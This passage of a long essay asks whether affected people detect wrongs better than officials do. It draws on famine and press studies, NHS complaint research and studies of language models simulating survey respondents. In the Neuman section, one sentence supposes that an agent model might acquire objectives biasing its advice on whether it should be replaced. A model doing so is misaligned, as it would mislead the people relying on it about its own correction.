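Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a famine. Rulers don't starve, so they need some other reason to prevent famines, and elections and hostile newspapers give them one. A free press also tells the government what is happening. During the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed tens of millions, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. According to Sen, the government in Beijing believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did.

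Critics have offered several counterexamples to Sen's claim. Perhaps 250,000 people died in southern Sudan in 1988 under an elected government, while militias it had armed raided villages there. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had elected governments and serious food crises, though Niger's president denied that his country had a famine. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not functioning democracies. They may be right, but if a famine is itself the sign that a democracy was not functioning, no case could refute the claim. A safer claim is that democracies with a free press have far fewer famines. Sudan also suggests that elections may not protect people like the starving southerners, who had little political influence in the capital and lived in a region where the government was at war with rebels.

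Sen's claim covers only sudden disasters. He and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary deprivation in India caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as the whole Chinese famine did. India's newspapers gave these deaths far less attention than droughts, because newspapers report events and chronic hunger is a lasting condition. This is a serious weakness in a free press as a detector of moral errors, which people have usually lived with for a long time.

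Besley and Burgess (2002) tested the more modest idea that informed voters make governments respond. Using data on the sixteen largest Indian states from 1958 to 1992, they measured how much food state governments distributed and how much they spent on disaster relief after harvests fell or floods damaged crops. Governments responded more where newspaper circulation was higher and elections were more competitive. A 10% fall in food production led to a rise in public food distribution of about 1% in a state with middling circulation and about 2.3% in a state with high circulation. The effect came from newspapers in local languages, not those in English or Hindi.

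Newspaper readership, unlike India's reserved seats, was not randomly assigned, so states where people read more newspapers may also have had citizens who were harder to ignore for other reasons. The finding also can't show whether the press told officials something new or embarrassed them into acting on what they already knew. Officials usually know about a drought without the press, so pressure seems the likelier explanation.

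### What patients see that staff do not

Hospitals allow a closer test of detection because staff and patients report on the same events through separate channels. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), staff file incident reports, patients and families can send written complaints, and official statistics record how many patients die.

The psychologists Alex Gillespie and Tom Reader developed a tool for coding complaints by the type and seriousness of the problems reported, and applied it to 1,110 complaints from across England (Gillespie and Reader 2018). About a third of the problems were clinical, a third concerned how staff treated people, and a third concerned management. Complainants described major or catastrophic harm in 23% of them. Gillespie and Reader found that complaints were most informative about three things that hospitals find hard to monitor: problems as patients entered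 or left the system, series of small failures across several departments, and omissions, especially failures to listen to a patient who had raised a concern. According to LSE's *Patient complaints reveal quality and safety 'blind spots' in healthcare delivery* (2018), 32% of the 2,074 problems arose at admission or after discharge. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found a similar pattern.

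Anyone who stays on one ward would probably miss such things, whereas a patient is present at every stage of her own treatment. But that study did not check whether staff had recorded the same problems. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues did check in *Getting the whole story* (2021), which compared 5,265 complaints with 81,077 staff reports over five years at a large London hospital group. They found 446 events in both. The complaints about these events also described 582 related problems that staff had not reported.

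Staff reports that matched a complaint were 5.8 times as likely as others to concern what the NHS classes as a Serious Incident. Staff filed more than a quarter of the matched reports only because a patient had raised the matter. Patients reported 78 of the events as causing major harm or death, but staff had recorded 69% of these as near misses or as causing little or no harm.

Staff usually write their reports soon after the event, while patients write later, when they know how things turned out. The difference between their accounts therefore doesn't show that staff played down the harm, though fear of blame may have led some of them to do so. Patients may also blame staff unjustly, as van Dael and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody independent decided who was right about each event. Only 7.6% of complaints matched any staff report, partly because many complaints were about matters such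 as appointments or rudeness, which staff would not report as safety incidents.

Death rates provide an outside check on complaints. *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020) compared 2,017 complaints from 59 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, with each trust's mortality indicator. The indicator divides actual deaths by the number expected given how ill the trust's patients were. Trained coders graded each clinical problem in the complaints as low, medium or high in severity.

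Hospitals whose complaints described more severe clinical problems tended to have higher death rates than expected (a correlation of 0.27). Staff's ratings of their own hospital's care also tracked mortality. The number of complaints relative to admissions, patients' survey scores, and the number of incidents staff reported were not associated with mortality. Information from staff explained about 3% of the variation in mortality between hospitals, and adding information from patients raised this to about 18%.

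This is fairly good evidence that complaints contain true information that hospitals would otherwise miss, but it comes from 59 hospitals and several measures, so chance could explain part of the relationship. The direction of the relationship is also unclear, because a hospital with more unexpected deaths will have more bereaved families, who will write more serious complaints. The complaints would then result from the deaths and give no warning of them.

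Gillespie and Reader (2022), in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, later used automated language analysis to find safety incidents in online comments by patients and families about care in England. Their measure was also associated with hospital death rates, but was largely unrelated to the number of incidents staff reported. Care Opinion's *Identifying patient safety issues* puts the number of stories at over 146,000 and concludes that patients were better than staff at detecting problems related to mortality. Care Opinion runs the website that published the stories, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The comparison was with staff's incident reports, which depend heavily on their willingness to report, and Reader and Gillespie's earlier study had found that staff surveys were associated with mortality.

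### The warnings at Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in central England suffered appalling neglect. Staff left some in soiled sheets and put food and water out of reach of others. Families complained to the hospital, and some formed a campaign group, Cure the NHS, after failing to get answers. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the many complaints had given graphic proof that something was seriously wrong, but that the system receiving them had neither treated them as a warning nor learned from them.

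The regulator eventually investigated because the hospital's death rate was unusually high, which managers had attributed to recording errors. A defender of rule by experts would expect outcome data to prompt an investigation in this way. But the data could not show what was happening on the wards. To learn that, the investigators needed patients and relatives, many of whom had already told the hospital. Reader (2022) later analysed the accounts they gave the inquiry of trying to report the risks.

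The hospital made much the same mistake as the Post Office, which handled each Horizon shortfall as a separate case. Van Dael, Reader and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from complaints in healthcare*, found that this is common. Most patients and families complain to improve care, but hospitals designed their procedures to answer one complainant at a time. A hospital can therefore answer every letter without noticing that many of them concern the same ward.

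Written complaints often come late too. In *The active patient*, published in October 2025, Reader and Gillespie analysed 1,857 complaints that patients and families had sent to English hospitals in 2013 and 2014. In about three quarters of them, the writers reported that they had already raised a safety concern with staff or corrected a problem themselves. Families had questioned a diagnosis or checked medicines, for example. The sample can't show how often speaking up works, because people whose concerns staff resolved on the spot had less reason to write. But it shows that a hospital that waits for formal complaints has often missed an earlier chance to act.

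### Who does not complain

NHS hospitals receive written complaints about roughly 3 in 1,000 admissions, but about one patient in ten suffers unintended harm during treatment. Most harmed patients therefore never complain. Researchers can learn something about them by asking patients directly. *Patients identification and reporting of unsafe events at six hospitals in Japan* (2012) found that only about a third of patients who had noticed something unsafe had told staff. The hospitals' reporting systems had recorded 17% of the unsafe events that inpatients described.

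Some patients who had kept quiet thought the problem was so obvious that staff must already know about it. Others weren't sure that it was a mistake, expected nothing to change, or feared that their treatment would suffer. The formal models cover fear and hopelessness, but a person can also stay silent out of misplaced confidence in the institution. For example, if everyone on a ward assumes that the nurses have noticed a broken alarm, nobody mentions it.

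In Britain, the difficulty of complaining adds to this. Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025) cites a national report from 2014, after the Mid Staffordshire scandal, in which people described complaining as too complex, very frustrating and mostly useless. Reader and Gillespie suggest that these barriers may explain why hospitals with few complaints were no safer. Patients may have come to regard poor care as normal, or staff may have steered them away from the formal procedure and recorded their complaints as informal queries.

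A reform that makes it easier to speak up can increase complaints, and so look harmful, even when nothing has got worse. Lakshmi Iyer and colleagues (2012) found that recorded crimes against women rose by almost half after Indian states introduced reserved seats for women in local government. Their evidence suggested that the rise came mostly from women reporting more of the crimes, perhaps because they expected the police to take them more seriously.

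City services allow a more direct measurement because the condition of a road can be checked independently of complaints. Constantine Kontokosta and Boyeong Hong (2021) compared calls to Kansas City's complaint line with an independent assessment of its streets. People in poor and minority neighbourhoods reported potholes and nuisances less often than the condition of their streets would predict, and focused their reports on more serious problems. A city that sent repair crews wherever people complained most would neglect the streets of those who had learned to expect less or had more urgent worries.

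Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2023) found a way to estimate under-reporting without inspections. When a second person reports the same fallen tree, the city already knows about it, so the time between the first report and later ones shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report things. They applied this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and found large differences between neighbourhoods. The method can't find a problem that nobody reports. But when an area produces few reports, it lets an official tell whether people there usually report problems, which she needs to know before concluding that the area has few.

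### Mistaken and strategic complaints

Records of false alarms are much sparser. Many of the complaints that investigators examine are not upheld. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practice, argues that this doesn't matter, because a patient who felt the need to complain has shown that something could improve. That view is reasonable for a clinic that wants to serve people better, but it doesn't help to decide whether the people affected are good detectors, because under it no complaint could count as a false alarm.

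A rejected complaint does not necessarily show that the complainant was wrong. The organisation she is complaining about is often the one that investigates, and the Post Office would have rejected nearly every complaint about Horizon. A better check is to ask patients about their concerns and have people with no stake in the case assess them. Researchers did something close to this when they interviewed 2,471 patients on 33 wards in three English trusts and had clinicians review every safety concern. The clinicians classed only a minority as safety incidents, but they were applying their profession's definition. Some of the remaining concerns were about problems that could still cause harm, such as poor communication or too few staff.

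Some complaints are strategic. Chattopadhyay and Duflo saw groups at village meetings pressing for their own share of the budget, and others protesting that the politically powerful got too much. Bigger and richer villages received more public goods per person, presumably because they could put pressure on the chief. These requests may all have been sincere, but they were better evidence of who could organise than of who needed the most.

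Complaint channels that are easy to use have a different problem. Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell (2016) studied noise complaints about American airports and found that Reagan National, near Washington, received 8,760 in 2015, 6,852 of them from a single household. The noise may well have been unbearable there, but an airport that counted complaints rather than complainants would conclude that the grievance was widespread. Online forms that anyone can fill in anonymously have the same problem, because they help frightened patients to complain but also make it easy for a campaign to submit many complaints.

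Making it harder to complain would reduce trivial complaints, but it would also silence people who lack time, confidence or good English, and they are often worse off to begin with. It seems better to keep complaining easy and spend more on checking complaints, since officials can discard unfounded ones but can't investigate those they never receive.

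## Tests of language models speaking for affected groups

Complaints cost money to collect and check, and many of the people with the most to complain about never write in. An authority might hope to avoid both problems by asking a language model how the people affected would answer its questions. A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers tell the model to speak as, for example, a Black woman living in America, and then ask it a question. They repeat this with other descriptions to produce a simulated survey, a method they call persona simulation.

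*Out of One, Many* (2022) made the early case for the method. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on American politics and called a set of simulated respondents a "silicon sample". It also introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the attitudes of different groups. It concluded that GPT-3's fidelity on politics was high enough for researchers to try out hypotheses on simulated people before paying real ones. Companies now sell simulated respondents for similar purposes.

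### Why a simulation might work or fail

Language models have learned from more memoirs, letters and forum posts than anyone could read, written by people of nearly every kind about their own lives. A model therefore resembles Jane, Lidal Dror's example of a white expert on the civil rights movement, who knows about Black people's suffering from what they wrote about it. If Dror is right that outsiders can learn nearly everything that matters in this way, a model trained on a group's writing might be able to predict what the group would object to.

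Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model told to speak as a blind person may draw on what others say about blind people, which they call misportrayal. Text rarely states who wrote it. A blind man who reviews a restaurant online usually has no reason to mention that he is blind, so the model can't connect his opinion with blindness. Phrases such as "a blind person" may come from sighted writers as often as from blind ones.

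They also expect flattening, meaning that the model's answers vary less than the group's, because training rewards a model for producing the likelier text. This argument seems incomplete. A model that predicted perfectly would give each continuation the probability it has in the training text, so anyone who sampled its answers often enough would get the rare ones too. Much of the flattening may come from later tuning, in which companies train the model to give replies that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like calm, balanced replies, so this tuning may make angry complaints rarer.

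### People, imitators and personas

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions with 3,200 online participants from 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined (such as Black women), age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves. Others imitated a group they did not belong to. For example, a White participant wrote what he thought a Black person would say. In July and August 2023 the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2, and Wizard Vicuna, a variant of Llama whose makers had removed moralising replies from its tuning data. They collected 100 answers per group from each model and from each of the two sets of participants.

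Most earlier tests had used multiple-choice questions, but here people and models answered in their own words. The questions covered what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, political issues on which the groups were likely to differ, and whether a given message was offensive. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether a model's answers were closer to those of real members or of the imitators.

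With six measures and four models, each group had 24 comparisons on the question about its own life. The simulated White person was significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of them, the person with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary person in 16. On the political questions, each group had 48 comparisons. The models were closer to the imitators in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Several measures score the same answers, so these counts are weaker evidence than they seem, but they are still far higher than chance would produce.

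Disadvantage alone does not explain the pattern, because White people fared worst on the question about their own lives, and Black and Asian people were not among the groups that the models consistently misportrayed. Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal affects groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention being White, and sighted people do much of the talking about blindness. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, whereas a blind person would probably talk about immigration itself.

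The models did no worse than usual on the messages that participants rated for offensiveness, because neither the participants' identities nor the personas changed the answers much. The researchers used only three messages and compared only people of different races, so this result provides little evidence about whether a model could tell when a remark offends one group and not another.

Flattening was more consistent. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every group and measure. The researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often gave answers about people ignoring their pronouns. A real participant explained that he identifies as transmasculine and uses both "he" and "they". Flattening may be the worse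 defect for someone looking for wrongs, because an objection can be a rare answer. An official who asked a hundred simulated prisoners about their food would probably get a hundred answers about its quality and might not learn about Nick's boiled egg.

Wang and colleagues tried some remedies, including giving the model a name instead of a label. Names carry more information because they often appear next to what their owners wrote. A name typical of a Black man, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought the model's answers closer to those of real Black men, though not all the way. Names worked less well for White people. They also don't indicate whether someone is blind or non-binary, so they don't help with two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

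Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not fix the flattening. GPT-4's answers were too alike at the default setting of 1.0, and at 1.4 they were nonsense and still less varied in meaning than people's answers. The researchers also tried other ways to widen the range of answers when the aim is only to collect ideas. Invented biographies, personality types and even star signs produced at least as wide a range as race, gender or age did, so variety is poor evidence that the model has drawn on anyone's experience.

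### How models rate marginalized groups

A model can also rate a group more negatively than people do. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared stereotypes in 193 people and five open-source models in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The people and the models rated 50 groups defined by several traits at once, such as Black transgender women. The models rated historically marginalized groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual men who are not transgender more positively.

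Khan and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the ratings in one set must move along the scale to match the other set. If ten people all rate a group 3 and a model rates it 4 ten times, the distance is 1. The average distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline of about 0.32, which they took from differences within the human ratings.

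They also proposed a Fidelity Parity Ratio to check whether a model is about equally faithful for different groups. A ratio of 1 would mean equal fidelity, and they treated anything below four fifths as a warning. American employment regulators use a similar rule of thumb, treating a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. All five models scored below four fifths for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. The ratio is useful because a model could imitate the public well on average and still do badly for the people an official most needs to hear from.

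The participants in this study judged other people's groups and perhaps their own, so the study does not test whether a model can speak for a group. People may also hide their prejudices from researchers, so the models could be reproducing opinions that people express online but not in a survey. If so, the comparison with human raters would count less against the models, but they would be no better at speaking for transgender women.

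*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews ways of validating simulations and cites several other studies in which models may have been less accurate for disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are underrepresented online. Some of these people have hardly written online at all. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

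### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have done much better at predicting what social scientists will find. The most impressive evidence is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a message while others read a different one or none, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards.

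The researchers had GPT-4 answer each version of each experiment in the role of many different Americans. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, in the German newspaper taz, the profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers predicted each effect by subtracting the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

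GPT-4 could have picked up published results from its training text, so the researchers checked the studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended. The correlation stayed high, and it stayed high for leading open models too. This is good evidence that a model can predict results it has not read, and that persona simulation does more than repeat old answers.

The model overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz, which adds that human forecasters did too. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, its predictions were less accurate but still comparable to those of expert forecasters. Bickley, an economist in Australia who wrote a commentary on the paper, notes that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone. He also reports some differences in accuracy that favoured White and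 Republican samples, although the model did fairly well across groups.

Similar work on other experiments has had more mixed results. Cui and colleagues ran 154 psychology experiments on GPT-4 and, according to *The AI interviewer*, reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a message persuades men but annoys women. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments but did worse on those about gender or outside the West. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which tested how people rate the accuracy of political headlines, concluded that models can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not reliably its size or how much it varies between groups.

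An official with six drafts of a letter about rent arrears could sensibly use a model that might predict which ones tenants would find most insulting, and discard those before showing tenants the rest. But she would have to write the drafts first. In these experiments, too, a researcher had already chosen what to vary and what to ask, and the model only predicted the reactions.

### Simulations built from a person's own words

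Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. Because people do not always give the same answers, the participants answered the questions twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched a person's answers 85% as accurately as the person did when answering again. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a simulation at that level would match 68% of them. Simulations given only demographic facts were less accurate, and their accuracy differed more between racial and political groups.

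A model is less likely to misportray people when it is given their own words. But an authority using this method still has to question each person for two hours, and anyone with a grievance could mention it then.

High accuracy can also be easier to reach than it sounds. If 65% of people choose the same answer to a typical question, a program that gives that answer for everybody will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) therefore separates three levels of fidelity: matching a question's average answer, matching both the average and the spread of answers, and matching how each person departs from the average. Shuffling the simulated answers among the participants leaves the average and the spread unchanged but destroys the match with individuals. Of 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers, 35 had checked only the average,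 11 had checked the spread, and 6 had compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* argues that richer descriptions of people have not produced a match with individuals.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language-model simulations of particular people, each built from that person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with those of their human originals at only about 0.2 on average, so they explained about 4% of the differences between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person. Their distortions included stereotyping and too little difference between individuals. An earlier version of the paper also reported that the twins were more accurate for people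 with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, who are not usually the ones an arrangement harms most.

Other studies have reached similar conclusions. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans and simulated them, giving the models anything from no information to full interview transcripts. The researchers recommended simulations only for exploration, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific would lose business if simulations replaced people, but another new study also found that AI twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on, as Gupta (2026) reports for Science News in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. However, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* found that simulations had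 modest success in predicting people's reactions on social media.

### A newer model against Pew's panel

Wang and colleagues ran four models in mid-2023, all now long out of date. They predicted that the problems would last as long as developers trained models on ordinary online text in the same way, but made no claim about models trained differently, for example on text labelled with its writers' identities.

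In spring 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's leading models. It used the model to build a digital twin of each of several thousand members of its national panel (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). The twins answered three surveys that the real members had recently taken. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that over nearly 300 questions the simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions.

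| | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Approve of Donald Trump's performance (April 2026) | 34% | 46% |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Trump not at all well | 40% | 3% |
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

Flattening persists in this model. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that on many questions the simulated public was nearly unanimous when the real public was divided. The model also tended to avoid the ends of a scale. None of the simulated adults said that "honest" describes Trump very well, and hardly any said that he does not keep his promises at all. An official who relied on this simulation would miss many of the angriest people and many of the most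 satisfied.

The twins were also less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 12.5 points for White adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Some of this gap could be chance, because a survey with fewer Black than White respondents measures Black adults' opinions less precisely. Chance is less likely to explain the 16.1-point error among Republicans and people who lean Republican, because they make up a large part of the panel.

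It is harder to say whether misportrayal persists, because Pew did not ask people to imitate other groups. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, as one would expect from a model that relies on the typical member of each group. For example, the model missed Republicans who had begun to object to their own side. Trump's approval among real Republicans and Republican leaners fell from 84% at the start of 2025 to 69% in April 2026, while the model put it at 88% in both January and April 2026.

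Choosing a different model would not have reliably solved the problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on partly different questions. GPT-5.1 came within five points of the survey result on face coverings, while Opus missed it by 21. Someone without the real survey would not have known which model to believe. *StereoTales* (2026) describes related research on what it calls machine bias, in which models give answers that vary little but lean in directions that change unpredictably from topic to topic, which makes the bias harder to correct than a constant lean.

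### Why the results differ

Ashokkumar and colleagues measured differences between conditions, while Pew compared the levels themselves, so their results need not conflict. Suppose that 40% of real people support a policy, and 45% do after reading an argument for it. A model that estimates 55% and 65% is wrong by 15 and 20 points, but it correctly predicts that the argument increases support, although it doubles the size of the effect. Subtracting one condition from the other removes any error common to both, but such errors remain in a direct comparison of levels.

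An official often needs to know how many people in a group object, such as how many tenants mind a new rule, and sometimes whether even a few do. She also needs to know how answers differ within the group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy separately for individuals, subgroups and the whole sample, because a single overall figure hides failures at one of these levels. It uses a standard statistic for the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. If a simulation makes the members of each group more alike than they are, that share rises even when every group's average is right, and readers would think the groups more divided than they are.

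The form of the question also matters. In a multiple-choice question, someone has already thought of the objection and the model only has to choose it. Carmita Wood's complaint could not have been an option on a 1975 form if the form's designers had no name for it. Answering in free text is closer to making a complaint, and Wang and colleagues found that models sounded like outsiders in their free-text answers.

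Accuracy also depends on how familiar the question is. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the pollster Elliott Morris with Leff and Enns, describes four experiments run for the survey firm Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, two of the most frequently polled questions. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, but Pew Research Center, which has no such product to protect, also found large errors on recent topics. Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) says errors were especially common where circumstances had changed after the model's training data ended. They were not confined to those cases, however, and Pew's results show that models can get even much-polled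 questions wrong.

New wording alone does not seem to be the problem. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a 2026 study in which GPT-4 estimated people's average answers to new personality questions before any of the 600 participants had answered them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 and 0.85. A new question about whether someone enjoys parties still concerns a familiar trait, and personalities change slowly, whereas opinions about masked immigration officers depended on events that were still unfolding.

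### Predicting an objection nobody has voiced

None of these researchers asked whether a model could predict a group's objection to an arrangement before the group made it, though some have come close on one part of the problem.

In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein trained a model on individual people's ratings of possibly offensive comments, so that it could estimate how members of the group a comment targets would rate it, even if most people saw nothing wrong. It was 22% better than a baseline model at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much the raters would disagree. This is an advance on telling a model to speak as a Black woman, because the model learned from how members of the group had rated similar comments. It could recognise new instances of offence, but only after raters had supplied examples and the researchers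 had decided to look for offensiveness.

Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tried to test how a model speaking for a community reacts to events it knows nothing about. They studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers, and conservative and liberal Twitter users during the 2024 American election. They instructed a model to speak for one of these communities, or trained it further to do so on posts from before an event, and then suppressed the parts of the model that carried its knowledge of the event. They gave it anonymised descriptions, such as reports of alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town, and sorted its replies into types.

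The event in that example was the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022. Russian bloggers had mostly responded with conspiracy theories, and Ukrainian bloggers with appeals to evidence and moral condemnation. Even without knowledge of the event, models speaking for a community produced a mix of responses similar to that community's real one, while models speaking for the opposing community did not. Models speaking for a community were also more consistent than models speaking for none. So a model can apparently apply a group's habits of response to a new event.

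It is unclear how far this extends to groups noticing that something is wrong with their own situation. The bloggers and partisans already had firm positions, so telling a model to write as a pro-Russian war blogger largely tells it what to say. Experts had also identified the types of response by reading the communities' real reactions, so a new kind of reply would have had no category of its own. Gerard and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they removed all knowledge of the events.

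Pew's survey hints that a model may underestimate a complaint that is gaining ground. The model somewhat overestimated how many Americans worry about the cost of healthcare and consumer goods, but greatly underestimated how many worry about the price of electricity. Americans have complained about medical bills for decades, and electricity is probably the newer grievance. One question can't establish a pattern, and people had already voiced this complaint by the time Pew asked. The assumption that a proxy would catch only 10% of new wrongs, compared with 75% of familiar ones, is therefore still a guess, and the true figure for current models could be much higher or lower.

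## Whether a simulated objection can replace a voiced one

Models are improving quickly, and some of the errors that Pew and others measured may not last. Suppose that in a few years a simulation of an authority's tenants gave the same answers as the tenants nine times out of ten. The authority could save money by questioning the simulation instead of the tenants, and might think it was also treating them better.

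### The case for replacement

A simulation can include people who seldom take part in consultations, such as those who are too ill, read poorly or haven't moved in yet. It also spares people from describing the same hardship to one official after another. Even Wang and colleagues, who found so much misportrayal, think simulations may be justified in pilot studies, or where real participants would cost too much or have to read distressing material. An official can also test ten drafts of a policy on simulated people before any draft has hurt anyone, whereas sub-postmasters could complain about Horizon only once it had begun to show false shortfalls.

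Real consultations can also shut out the people they are meant for. In March 2025 the British government published plans to change disability benefits and invited comments. DPO Forum England (2025), a network of disabled people's organisations, complained to the minister that easy-to-read and other accessible versions did not appear until the start of April. From the first day, a simulated sample could have included the people who needed those versions, though models tend to be less accurate about people who write little online.

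In *Justice After Identity*, the media scholar W. Russell Neuman (2026) gives a more ambitious reason to consult models. John Rawls pursued impartiality by asking people to imagine themselves behind a veil of ignorance that hides their identities, but a rich person who does this still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Neuman suggests that a language model might approach impartiality the opposite way, because it holds traces of many identities and has none of its own. It also loses nothing when taxes rise. He calls this possibility a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere". If he is right, a model might detect a burden that no official has felt, and it would have no motive to overlook it.

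Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives three other explanations for a model's fair-sounding answer. The model might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the inclusive language that companies reward in later training. To tell these apart, he proposes giving a model dilemmas about invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, with a stated size, income and level of health for each. If the model's answers change when familiar groups replace the invented ones and the facts stay the same, it is responding to the names. Researchers could also describe a society in which the historically dominant group is now the poorest, and see whether the model protects the group that is actually worst off.

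Even a perfectly impartial judge might not side with the person who objects. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but reached a different conclusion. In an invented example, a rule gives nine people 2 units of welfare each and takes 10 from a tenth. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten gains 0.8 on average, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts the rule. Rawls would give priority to whoever ends up worst off, and might well reject it.

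Neuman also sets limits on the idea. Besides the problem of outsiders describing marginalized groups, he notes that affluent, well-connected people produce more of the text that models learn from. Developers can add missing voices, but deciding how much weight each should get is itself a question of justice. A model that works as a long-term agent inside an organisation might also acquire objectives that bias its advice, for example on whether the model should be replaced. Neuman would therefore use simulations to anticipate objections and find neglected arguments, but leave authority with accountable institutions in which the people affected take part. He says a government that consulted a model in place of a community would be practising "technocratic ventriloquism".

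### Models have a position too

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Neuman's phrase in *From Bias to Positionality*. They say that a model always speaks from somewhere, whereas companies present their models as speaking from nowhere and Neuman suggests everywhere. A model's position builds up in layers as developers choose and filter the training text, raters reward some answers over others, the company writes down principles, the business that uses the model adds instructions that it usually keeps secret, and the user steers the conversation.

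Each layer can remove voices without anyone intending it. The filter meant to remove harmful content from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed text in African American English and text by or about LGBTQ people. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite an audit in which the framing of a conversation explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a test of political outlook. Other research suggests that a model can keep its own manner when it takes on a persona, so a simulated tenant may still answer partly as a polite assistant.

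Neuman acknowledges most of this, so the two sides differ mainly in emphasis. A model's position could be narrower than humanity's and still be wider than that of any single official. Murray-Rust and colleagues say, more practically, that people can contest a position only if somebody states it. They mention Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, whose training text the community governs under a licence. An authority that uses a simulation could at least publish which model it used and what instructions it gave. Otherwise tenants would not know what to challenge and might trust the answers more than they should.

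### New wrongs leave no trace in old text

People give at least four reasons why simulated objections can't replace real ones. Better models might resolve the concerns about what officials can know, but they would not resolve the concerns about who has the authority to object.

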